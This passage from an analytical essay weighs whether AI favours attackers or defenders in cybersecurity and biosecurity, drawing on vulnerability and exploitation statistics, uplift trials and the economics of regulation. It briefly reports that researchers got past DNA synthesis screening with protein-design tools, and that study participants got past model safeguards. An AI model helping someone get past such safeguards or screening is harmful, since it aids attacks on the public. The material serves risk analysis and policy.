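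| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, uses a smaller count and draws a harsher conclusion. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total findings grew by nearly 12,000 between early September and early November, while the number marked fixed grew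 by 15.

Cornelißen checked these figures against Anthropic's and explains most of the gap between 217 and 629. The larger number includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a patch, even if they never replied to Anthropic, so it is the better measure of how many flaws have been fixed. Neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release, which is already more than VulnCheck's 217.

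VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Anthropic says that 94.2% of its findings are genuine, but that rate covers only the 6,376 of 37,966 findings that outside security firms have reviewed. It also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as genuine. By early November, curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had gone through 34 of a batch of 45 reports and decided that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor, while nine still needed an assessment. In an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. This casts doubt on Epoch AI's suggestion in June that judging severity was one of the model's strengths.

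Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. VulnCheck treats this as a failure, since the longer a report waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. People who use the software still benefit, because the flaw is fixed regardless of who gets credit. The rise in duplicates also supports Anthropic's reason for cutting its 90-day limit, because an attacker with similar tools could have found the same flaws during the wait.

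The shortage of people who can check reports is hard to avoid. Anthropic calls human review the step that limits its pace, and in October it launched a scanner that sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them, leaving the maintainers to check them. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company reorganised Glasswing into tiers of access the same month, and that experts still considered fixing flaws to be the bottleneck. Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller AI search, checks every finding before sending it. He has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He has an obvious interest in that comparison, and 120 reports are far easier to check than 5,000, but his results suggest that careful reports get fixed.

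### Twice as many flaws

The same imbalance appears in the totals for all software. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs by 13 November 2026. A second count had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck researcher Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities. Little of it comes directly from Glasswing, since only 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total, credit Anthropic. No security team can patch everything at this rate, and Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends prioritizing fixes by evidence of exploitation, how exposed the system is, and what a break-in would do to the business.

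According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit a stable share of these flaws, about 1.4%. If the share had been 1.4% in both years, the number of exploited flaws would have more than doubled along with the total, from about 670 (1.4% of 48,150) to about 1,400 (1.4% of 100,222), with almost seven weeks of 2026 still to go.

The real increase appears to be smaller, because the share used to be higher. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at 1.9% in the first half of 2025 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's list gained 884 exploited flaws in 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026), so 1,400 would be a rise of nearly 60%. In *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, only 10% more than in the previous six months, while new CVEs rose by 45%.

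Other analyses produced different numbers. Cisco's research unit Talos found that CVEs had risen by 105% in a year and additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws by 37%, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Google put the growth in exploitation at almost 100%, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. These analyses use different records and cover different periods, so their figures should not be averaged. Exploitation rose in all three, but in two of them it rose much less than discovery.

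Many flaws from 2026 could still join the lists of exploited flaws, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, roughly the same as in earlier periods, and the share that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. Garrity interprets this as a real but modest effect, which seems right on the figures up to June.

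Part of the fall from 1.9% to 1.4% in the share of flaws exploited may also reflect a change in record-keeping. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the count of recorded flaws without affecting the count of exploited ones. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, shows the two counts side by side and, by design, does not divide one by the other.

Microsoft's monthly releases show how far the number of known flaws can exceed the number attackers exploit. Before June 2026, the releases covered an average of about 100 flaws a month, according to Talos. September's release covered 975, of which attackers had already exploited three, and October's covered 1,415, of which they had exploited one. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has finished checking old code. If it does, these months will look like an expensive one-time cleanup. But the surge could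 become permanent if programmers using AI add new flaws as quickly as AI finds them.

### Attacks that used AI

Attackers use AI. foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos* notes that the 2025 International AI Safety Report treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical, while the 2026 edition covers real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level groups. In such attacks, people stay involved but leave much of the work to the AI.

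Withers (2025) points out in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that cyberattacks played a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though many experts had expected them to be decisive. A sophisticated attack took months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which made it hard to time with the movements of an army. AI that did most of that work would remove this difficulty.

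AI products have also become targets. Garrity found 28 exploited flaws in AI systems in the first half of 2026, including some in tools for building AI agents. In some cases attackers stole login details, probably for AI services, and installed software that mines cryptocurrency at the victim's expense.

AI's share of the total is unknown. Victims can usually see what an attacker did, but not whether a person or a model directed the attack. No one can monitor open-weight models on private machines either, so the documented cases are a minimum.

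Flaws that researchers find with AI and disclose don't appear to be especially dangerous. Garrity matched 1,061 of them against the list of exploited flaws and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. But the sample leaves out any flaw that a criminal finds with AI and keeps secret, and flaws of that kind do the most harm.

### Who can keep up?

Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* is the broadest attempt to determine which side AI will help. It collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, nine that defenders do, and 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, then examines how AI might change each. For example, attackers need to succeed only once and can choose when to strike, while defenders design the networks under attack and can prepare to recover. Lohn identifies 44 likely effects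 of AI and concludes that cybersecurity is too varied for a single answer.

AI often both strengthens and weakens the same organisation's security. According to CSET's summary of the work, AI could replace people who make well-known mistakes, but AI components are often vulnerable themselves. Defenders could gain more than attackers if AI reliably does the jobs that now overwhelm them and if they can keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. Anthropic's backlog of 4,458 reports of unpatched flaws suggests that defenders aren't yet keeping up for much open-source software.

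Withers thinks AI has so far helped defenders on balance, by letting them do more and respond to attacks as they happen, but gives three reasons this could reverse. Full automation would let an attack run from start to finish at machine speed. Unreliable AI does more damage to a defender, who has to keep a system working, than to an attacker who doesn't mind breaking things. The best results also increasingly require a lot of computing power for each task, which a defender has to buy for every system it owns.

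Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power to search one system thoroughly costs $1,000. A hospital group with 5,000 systems would pay $5 million to search them all, while an attacker who picked the ten most promising would pay $10,000. AISI's tests fit this worry, since Mythos Preview kept improving up to the largest computing budget AISI allowed.

But software makers can spread the cost. Mozilla's search protects everyone who installs the new Firefox, including the hospital group, at almost no cost to each. Withers's problem is worst for whatever an organisation doesn't share with others, such as how it has connected its machines and who has the passwords, because no software company will search that for free.

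Lohn distinguishes large organisations, such as major banks, that can pay skilled teams to watch their networks around the clock from small and medium-sized ones that can afford neither large teams nor the most talented people. Criminals also lock up the files of schools and hospitals for ransom. A small clinic depends on others to supply patches and on its own ability to install them. American government guidance now recommends installing the most urgent patches within as little as three days. A bank may manage that, but a clinic with one part-time technician probably can't, especially if an update might stop a scanner from working.

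The exploitation figures give some indirect support to this concern. A third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, the software behind ordinary websites, and many of those were in add-ons for WordPress. Small organisations rely heavily on such software and often have nobody whose job is to update it. The list doesn't show who the victims were, so the link to small organisations remains a plausible guess.

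Firefox and the clinic may both be typical. If so, AI is making well-funded software safer but leaving some of the organisations that use it more exposed, because attackers learn about more flaws while these organisations install fixes as slowly as before.

### More activity or a shift in the balance?

Most of the figures that people quote about AI and hacking measure how busy the two sides are.

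| Common figure | Why it can rise without a shift towards attackers | A better figure |
|---|---|---|
| New CVEs | More people are searching, and more organisations can issue numbers | Serious flaws that a fixed amount of searching still finds in the same program |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | Some are duplicates, minor or not flaws at all | Days from discovery until most affected machines have the patch |
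| Exploited flaws | Attackers can switch to new flaws without reaching more victims | Break-ins and losses per 1,000 organisations, by size |
| Scores on hacking tests | The test network may have no defenders | Success rate against networks that people and AI are defending |
| Attacks that used AI | AI may have replaced older tools | All successful attacks, whatever the attackers used |

Data on losses from cyberattacks would come closest to showing what has happened, because losses depend on how many attacks are attempted, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The data would need to include defenders' spending and the cost of precautionary shutdowns. Otherwise, a country that doubled its security budget to keep break-ins level would appear no worse off.

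Some projects received help through Glasswing months before others, so researchers could compare how often attackers later exploited each group's software. The comparison would be imperfect, since Anthropic prioritises serious flaws and attackers may prefer the same programs, but it would be better evidence of whether Glasswing protects software than another count of the flaws found.

National totals could still hide a shift in who loses money. Suppose ten banks lose $4 million each to hackers every year and 1,000 clinics lose $40,000 each, for a total of $80 million. AI then cuts each bank's losses to $3 million and raises each clinic's to $50,000. The total is still $80 million, so a regulator who looked only at that figure would miss that every clinic was losing 25% more.

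## Is biology a case where defense cannot keep up?

A software company can fix a flaw once and send the patch to millions of machines at almost no cost per copy. But to stop a new disease, people have to notice the outbreak, identify the cause, develop a vaccine or treatment, test it, manufacture it and deliver it to one patient after another, all while the disease keeps spreading. Biology is therefore the main example of a field where attackers may keep an advantage even if both sides have equally good AI.

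### Harm that spreads by itself

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people catch a new disease and each infected person infects two others a week later. After ten weeks, more than 10,000 people are catching it each week (10 × 2^10), although the attacker has done nothing since the first day. Defenders who can start an effective response two weeks earlier face a quarter as many new cases.

The same arithmetic also helps defenders, because they don't have to protect everyone. If they prevent more than half of the infections, each patient infects fewer than one other person on average and the outbreak shrinks. This is harder with an unfamiliar disease, for which no vaccine exists yet. Bengio and colleagues mention measures that could help against many diseases, such as reducing indoor transmission and developing antiviral drugs that work on a broad range of viruses. A country can put these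 in place before it knows what the threat is.

This reasoning doesn't apply to biological weapons that don't spread from person to person. A contagious weapon can also infect the attacker's own side, which presumably deters most governments, but not someone who wants to kill as many people as possible.

### The study behind the claim

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that "one study suggests that offence is currently favoured" in biosecurity, and that AI may tilt the balance further. The study is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (RAND, 2025), by Casey Aveggio and three colleagues. Its subtitle, *Identifying and Describing High-Level Asymmetries*, suggests that it compares the two sides' circumstances rather than estimating how often attacks would succeed.

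Moulange writes in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that the study identifies five asymmetries, four of which favour misuse. One of the four is the speed at which a pathogen spreads. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, another summary, identifies the exception as access to tools and knowledge, which still favours defenders but may not for long. Moulange calls the study the best and most detailed investigation of the question he has seen. He also helped write the Safety Report, so his praise isn't independent support for what the report says.

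The five asymmetries don't carry equal weight, so the fact that four favour attackers doesn't settle the question. If almost nobody could make a biological weapon, it would matter much less how fast one could spread. AI bears most directly on the asymmetry that favours defenders, because it gives people knowledge that used to take years of training. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) asserts that this is already happening, and that language models can give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. Experiments are needed to show whether such guidance lets people do anything they couldn't do before.

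### Large gains on paper

An attacker with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Much of that skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is tacit knowledge that people learn by doing the work and find hard to write down. Researchers studying this risk use written questions or harmless substitute tasks, because asking volunteers to make a weapon might break national laws or international treaties, even as part of a study.

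The largest uplift appears in work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading models with novices who had only the internet. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, both with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

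AI raised accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%, which is a large gain. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question, and the novices may well have had longer.

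AI gave novices no advantage on one long virology task, where they averaged 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper in advance, and they suspect this removed the part of the job where AI helps most, finding the right source. However, they also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

Zhang and colleagues are less convincing when they conclude that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use. They infer this from the nearly 90% of participants with AI who gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. But a biology test question can look a lot like coursework, so a model that answers it might still refuse someone openly planning an attack.

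### Small gains in the laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from a randomized trial by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The other 76 used the internet with access to AI blocked.

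Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that served as harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a virus. They got safety training and an objective for each task, but no instructions. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
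|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| What happened | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people finished, five without AI and four with it. AI made no detectable difference to the completion rate, which everyone had expected it to at least double.

However, the trial does not rule out an effect. So few people finished that the result is statistically compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

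There were also signs of a modest benefit. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

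This estimate lets us check the earlier worry that gains at several steps multiply. If each of three tasks became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and nothing else changed, the whole sequence would become about 2.7 times as likely to succeed (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4). But the same analysis put the gain for the three core tasks together at only 1.3 times. We see no sign of multiplication in the trial, though the uncertainty is too wide to rule it out.

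### Why good answers don't produce good experiments

Whoever writes a test question has already done part of the work by recognising the problem and describing it in the right technical terms. A novice whose cell culture is dying may not know what to ask, and may not notice if the answer is wrong. Even with a correct answer, they still have to carry out the procedure themselves.

The laboratory trial gives some support to each part of this explanation. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often got details wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show someone how to do something. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more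 convinced that it would have helped.

The written tests also suggest that novices get less out of AI than it can offer. In one test, on molecular biology, a model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. This is reassuring about today's novices, but the gap could shrink as people gain experience with AI or as software takes over more of the work. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents can already operate some laboratory equipment.

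The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and some simplified tasks, and they never had to combine the steps into a single project. But they couldn't get help from other people or study outside the sessions, and they had to stop after eight weeks, while a real group might spend years on the problem.

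### Experts and later models

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novices are the wrong people to test, because AI will make experts dangerous first. This is plausible because someone with laboratory training can recognise a bad answer, ask a better question, and already has the manual skills that the novices lacked. They may still need knowledge from a neighbouring speciality, which a language model is good at supplying.

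A small relative gain for experts can also matter more than a large one for novices. Suppose 1,000 novices each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding at some attack, and AI triples that chance. The expected number of successes rises by 0.02. If ten experts each have a 1 in 100 chance and AI raises that chance by half, the expected number rises by 0.05. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how many people in either group would try.

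Developers have tested experts on written plans. The Mythos Preview system card describes trials involving 33 biologists with PhD-level training. Those with AI earned 64% of the available marks and those with only the internet earned 37%, a statistically significant difference, but even the best plans were not fully workable. No laboratory trial like Active Site's seems to have been run with experts. It would be hard to run because experts vary more than novices, which makes it harder to form two comparable groups. A postdoc and a professor with twenty years in virology would both count as experts.

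The models in the trials are also old. Active Site's ended in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to its participants only for the last two weeks or so. Developers' own assessments have changed since then. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra biological safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had run a trial in which Claude Opus 4 gave people substantial help with tasks related to acquiring a weapon, compared with the internet alone, but said it had no definitive proof that the model had crossed its danger threshold. (Developers' early trials were often tiny. Zhang and colleagues mention samples of 8 to 10 people.)

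By September 2026 Anthropic had gone further. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, the company judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model can't yet replace the rare experts someone would need to develop a new one. These are a developer's judgements, not laboratory results, but they deserve some weight because Anthropic has a commercial reason not to announce that its product could help someone make a weapon.

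Government risk teams at Britain's AISI and its American counterpart also now treat a major terrorist attack using AI, whether biological, chemical or digital, as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026). Calling an attack credible does not specify how likely it is, and as the paper's title implies, none had yet happened.

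### Defenses that don't depend on the model

AI also helps the people who prevent and treat disease. In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI the sixteenth technology on its list of priorities. The commission's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for investment in AI that can spot outbreaks, diagnose disease and help develop treatments. According to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts that attackers have an advantage in biology but thinks technology could conceivably reverse it. The essay also mentions Rosalind Biodefense, an OpenAI programme intended to speed up defensive work.

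AI is likely to help some parts of the defense more than others. It may help design a vaccine in days, but people still have to run clinical trials, build factories and persuade the public to take it. Earlier detection may therefore help more, since in the example above each week gained halves the number of new cases when the response starts.

Governments can also make an attack harder where the attacker needs something physical. Laboratories routinely buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers. Before filling an order, a supplier can compare the sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, and it places little burden on legitimate scientists. But how much it protects depends on how many suppliers take part.

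AI can also help people get past the screening. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a team at Microsoft used open-source protein-design tools to get around it and then helped to fix the weakness. The bioengineer Drew Endy wasn't sure that the fix would be enough. He and his colleagues asked whether it is easier to use AI to design a harmful molecule with a new function or to use AI to detect one that nobody has seen before, and he said he still didn't know. Screening relies partly on recognising known threats, so it should work better against copies of those than against new ones.

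*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends checking customers' records before making DNA, enforcing existing rules on materials and equipment, watching for outbreaks, and improving the ability to trace an attack to its source. Future of Life Institute's *How AI Shifts the Offense-Defense Balance in Biosecurity*, an interview with the policy specialist Paul-Enguerrand Fady, adds stockpiles and crisis planning. All of these would also help against an attacker who never used AI, and several would help in a natural pandemic. It is much less clear how well they would work against AI-assisted attacks, since Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence for most such measures.

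Restricting scientific data has a bigger downside. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND proposal for tiered access, so that only legitimate scientists could get the data most open to misuse. Companies already keep much of their data private, so the main concern is open data from universities and research institutes. But researchers publish that data so that others can use it to cure diseases, and limiting access could slow that work.

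### Does AI add harm, and does one model add any?

The first premise of the repaired argument is that AI adds harm on balance. Biology supports this premise better than cybersecurity does, because a single successful attack could do enormous damage and defenders respond slowly. But even if biology strongly favours attackers today, AI might not make it more dangerous if the difficulty of getting materials and practical skill continues to stop nearly everyone.

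Laboratory evidence up to the middle of 2025 suggests roughly that for novices working alone. For trained people using the models of late 2026, the evidence points towards more risk, but it consists of written plans and developers' judgements. Nobody has measured how much AI has reduced the harm that an outbreak would do, which is the other half of the premise. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) describes gains in detection and crisis response as well as more sophisticated threats, and responds with a list of research questions. The first premise is therefore plausible in biology but unproven, and whether a government should act on a small chance of a very large harm is a separate question.

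The second premise, that a particular model adds harm beyond its substitutes, has less support. These trials all compared AI with the internet, rather than a new model with the best one people could already download. If open-weight models are less than a year behind closed ones, anyone can probably now get whatever help the closed models of mid-2025 gave, and withholding one of those models would achieve very little.

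Specialised biological tools are another substitute. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey that rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. So about one in seven of the best tools (0.23 × 0.615 = 0.14) is both risky and free to download. In a separate survey, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

But substitutes may be easier to limit in biology than in hacking. Developers can remove the most dangerous biological material from an open-weight model's training text. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective as safeguards added after training at stopping people from retraining a model for harm, though it may also make the model less useful for legitimate biology. If developers of open-weight models did this consistently, a closed model that kept the knowledge could be well ahead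 of its substitutes in biology even if it was only a few months ahead in programming, so a regulator would need to measure the gap between closed and open-weight models separately for biology.

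## Why would government need to act, and should it wait for harm?

The third premise of the repaired argument is that developers, customers and insurers will not correct the problem themselves. The usual reason to expect this is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-makers. Air pollution is the textbook example. A factory saves money by not fitting filters, and its neighbours breathe the smoke.

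### Who pays for an early release?

Suppose a developer has finished a model and could test it for up to four more months. Each month of testing costs the developer $10 million in lost sales but lets testers find and block some of the ways people could misuse the model. The developer bears 30% of any harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and strangers bear the rest. All the figures are invented.

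| Months of testing | Expected harm | Harm plus cost of delay | Developer's own costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $30 million |
| 1 | $60 million | $70 million | $28 million |
| 2 | $35 million | $55 million | $30.5 million |
| 3 | $20 million | $50 million | $36 million |
| 4 | $12 million | $52 million | $43.6 million |

Three months of testing has the lowest total cost. But the developer's own costs are lowest with one month of testing, so it releases the model then. Releasing it two months early saves the developer $8 million and costs everyone else $28 million.

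The owner of a program faces a similar choice about patches. Say a company sells booking software to clinics and knows of four flaws, each costing $20,000 to fix. If it leaves them alone, the expected losses are $200,000, $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000, so the first three are worth fixing. But if the clinics bear three quarters of the losses, the company's own share is $50,000, $15,000, $7,500 and $2,500, and it fixes only the first. The clinics might pay extra for safer software, but they can't inspect the code, so a company that spends more on patches has trouble proving it.

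Externalities can also be good. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, notes that economists usually worry about new technologies spreading too slowly, not too fast. Suppose each month of delay also costs the model's users $20 million in lost benefits. Then the one month of testing that the developer already chooses is best for everybody. The third premise therefore holds only if the share of the harm that falls on others is larger than the share of the benefit that goes to them. That is plausible for misuse, since the people who benefit are often paying customers and the victims are often strangers.

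### Liability, insurance and reputation

If the developer in the table were liable for all the harm, its own costs would equal the total costs, and it would test for three months without any official telling it to. Liability is still a government rule, but it lets the developer, which knows the most about its model, decide how long to test.

Insurance can help by turning a rare, huge loss into a yearly premium. An insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to charge careful developers less. Reputation works when the harm falls on customers. A clinic whose booking system keeps failing will find another supplier, but a chatbot's subscribers have much less reason to leave when a fraudster uses it to rob someone else.

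All three work badly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. A firm worth $1 billion might have a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm expects to pay only $10 million (1% of $1 billion), because it can't pay more than it has. It would therefore refuse to spend $50 million on a precaution that removed the danger completely. It also has little reason to buy insurance against claims it would never have to pay in full. A government could make insurance compulsory, but insurers would have to price a kind of disaster that has never happened.

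Victims may also be unable to show which model, if any, an attacker used. If they can trace one attack in five, the developer expects to pay for a fifth of the harm. A court could multiply the damages by five to make up for this, but larger awards bring back the problem of firms that can't pay. Tracing should be easier with a hosted model, whose developer can keep records, than with an open-weight model on a criminal's own computer.

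The law often can't punish or deter the person most to blame. A gang may operate in a country that won't extradite its members, and someone willing to die in an attack won't fear a lawsuit. That leaves the developer, but courts are reluctant to hold developers liable for what their customers do.

In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) count the threat of lawsuits among the main deterrents to companies building AI that could hurt large numbers of people. But they doubt that current American law gives companies the right incentives, and want legislatures to start reforming it. They also point out that a group of AI companies might write better safety standards than a government could, but would have no legal power over a company that ignored them.

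The third premise is therefore weakest for ordinary failures that hurt paying customers and strongest for rare, enormous harms to strangers. Waiting for harm before acting is also most dangerous in those rare cases.

### Waiting to learn

Courts award damages after harm has occurred. A government that wants to act earlier has to decide how much to restrict a technology before anyone knows how harmful it is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) presents an economic model of this decision.

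Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, which all start with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors at once, which they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after discovering that students learn less with them.

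Nobody knows in advance whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming. In one model's main example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if it is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Sectors that haven't switched to the new technology can't get stuck with it if a disaster happens, so it makes sense for the sectors with the least to lose to switch first and for the others to follow as everyone grows more confident that no disaster is coming.

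In a simple version of the model, a sector should switch when the extra output it would gain this year is larger than the loss it should expect from a disaster this year:

N − O > h × k × [O / (r − g) + (d − 1) × N / (r − G)]

N and O are the yearly outputs of the new and old technologies, and G and g are their growth rates. The chance of a disaster this year is h, the chance of being unable to switch back is k, the damage is d times N, and r is the discount rate. The square brackets contain the losses of a sector that can't switch back. Every year from then on, it misses the old technology's output and suffers a net loss of (d − 1) × N, which is the damage minus the new technology's output. Dividing each growing stream of losses by r minus its growth rate gives its present value.

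This last step produces the paper's most surprising result. At a 4% discount rate, a loss of $1 a year is worth $71 today if it grows by 2.6% a year and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. The table applies the formula to a sector in year 40, using the paper's main example and damage of three times output. All amounts are multiples of the old technology's yearly output.

| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
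|---|---|---|
| Extra output this year | 0.27 | 1.05 |
| Expected loss from a disaster this year | 0.19 | 1.72 |
| Should the sector switch? | Yes | No |

The faster technology offers nearly four times the gain but about nine times the expected loss. The sector should wait about 35 years before switching to the slower technology, but about 48 years before switching to the faster one. For the whole economy, Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years with the slower technology and almost 60 with the faster one. Delay also matters less when growth is fast, because more of the technology's value lies in the distant future.

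The result depends on damages being large and growing with the technology's abilities. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman show that if the damage stays fixed, faster growth means adoption should be faster, and the whole process takes much less time. The same is true in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's benefit. They argue that many of the feared harms grow with ability, since a better model can write better disinformation.

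That is reasonable for disinformation but less certain for hacking. If AI eventually finds and fixes nearly every flaw, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory, the harm would rise at first and then fall. The model doesn't include defenders. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented misuse. They also stress that nobody knows the true values of the inputs, so the 40 and 60 years only illustrate the model's logic.

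### Why one rule for every sector isn't enough

Companies in this economy adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. If the company in the table bore damage of 1.7 times its output instead of 3, it would switch to the slower-growing technology after about 26 years instead of 35.

A government could correct this by setting a tax on each sector's use of the technology equal to the expected damage that its companies don't pay for. But it would need to know the expected damage in every sector. A single tax rate for all sectors is simpler and can help, but it can't change the order in which sectors switch.

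Suppose AI disinformation would badly damage society but make money for social media companies, while AI mistakes in hospitals would do less damage, and the hospitals would have to pay for most of it. Without a tax on AI use, the social media companies adopt AI first, although they should adopt it last. The same tax on both delays both, but the social media companies still adopt it first. A uniform tax can produce the best outcome only if the sectors that would do the most damage to society also expect the most damage to themselves.

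Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential damage can adopt the technology at any time and the rest must wait until a set date. They prove that, under their assumptions, some version of this policy is better than no regulation, and in general it works better still when combined with a uniform tax. The regulator still has to know which sectors are dangerous and choose a sensible date. The policy is also much better suited to schools and banks than to criminals, who won't obey the delay.

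### Learning by using

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where people discover a harm only once the technology is in use, and sooner if more people use it.

His model lasts two periods, which we can treat as years. Suppose that using AI everywhere brings benefits of 100 a year, with a 35% chance that it also does harm of 300 a year, for a net loss of 200. If people use it everywhere in the first year, they learn for certain whether it does this harm. If half of them use it, they have a 50% chance of learning this. With lab learning, the chance in this example is 50% however many people use it. The table gives the expected gain over both years, ignoring discounting.

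| Use in the first year | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Half | 27.5 | 10 | 27.5 | 10 |
| Everywhere | 60 | −10 | 25 | −10 |

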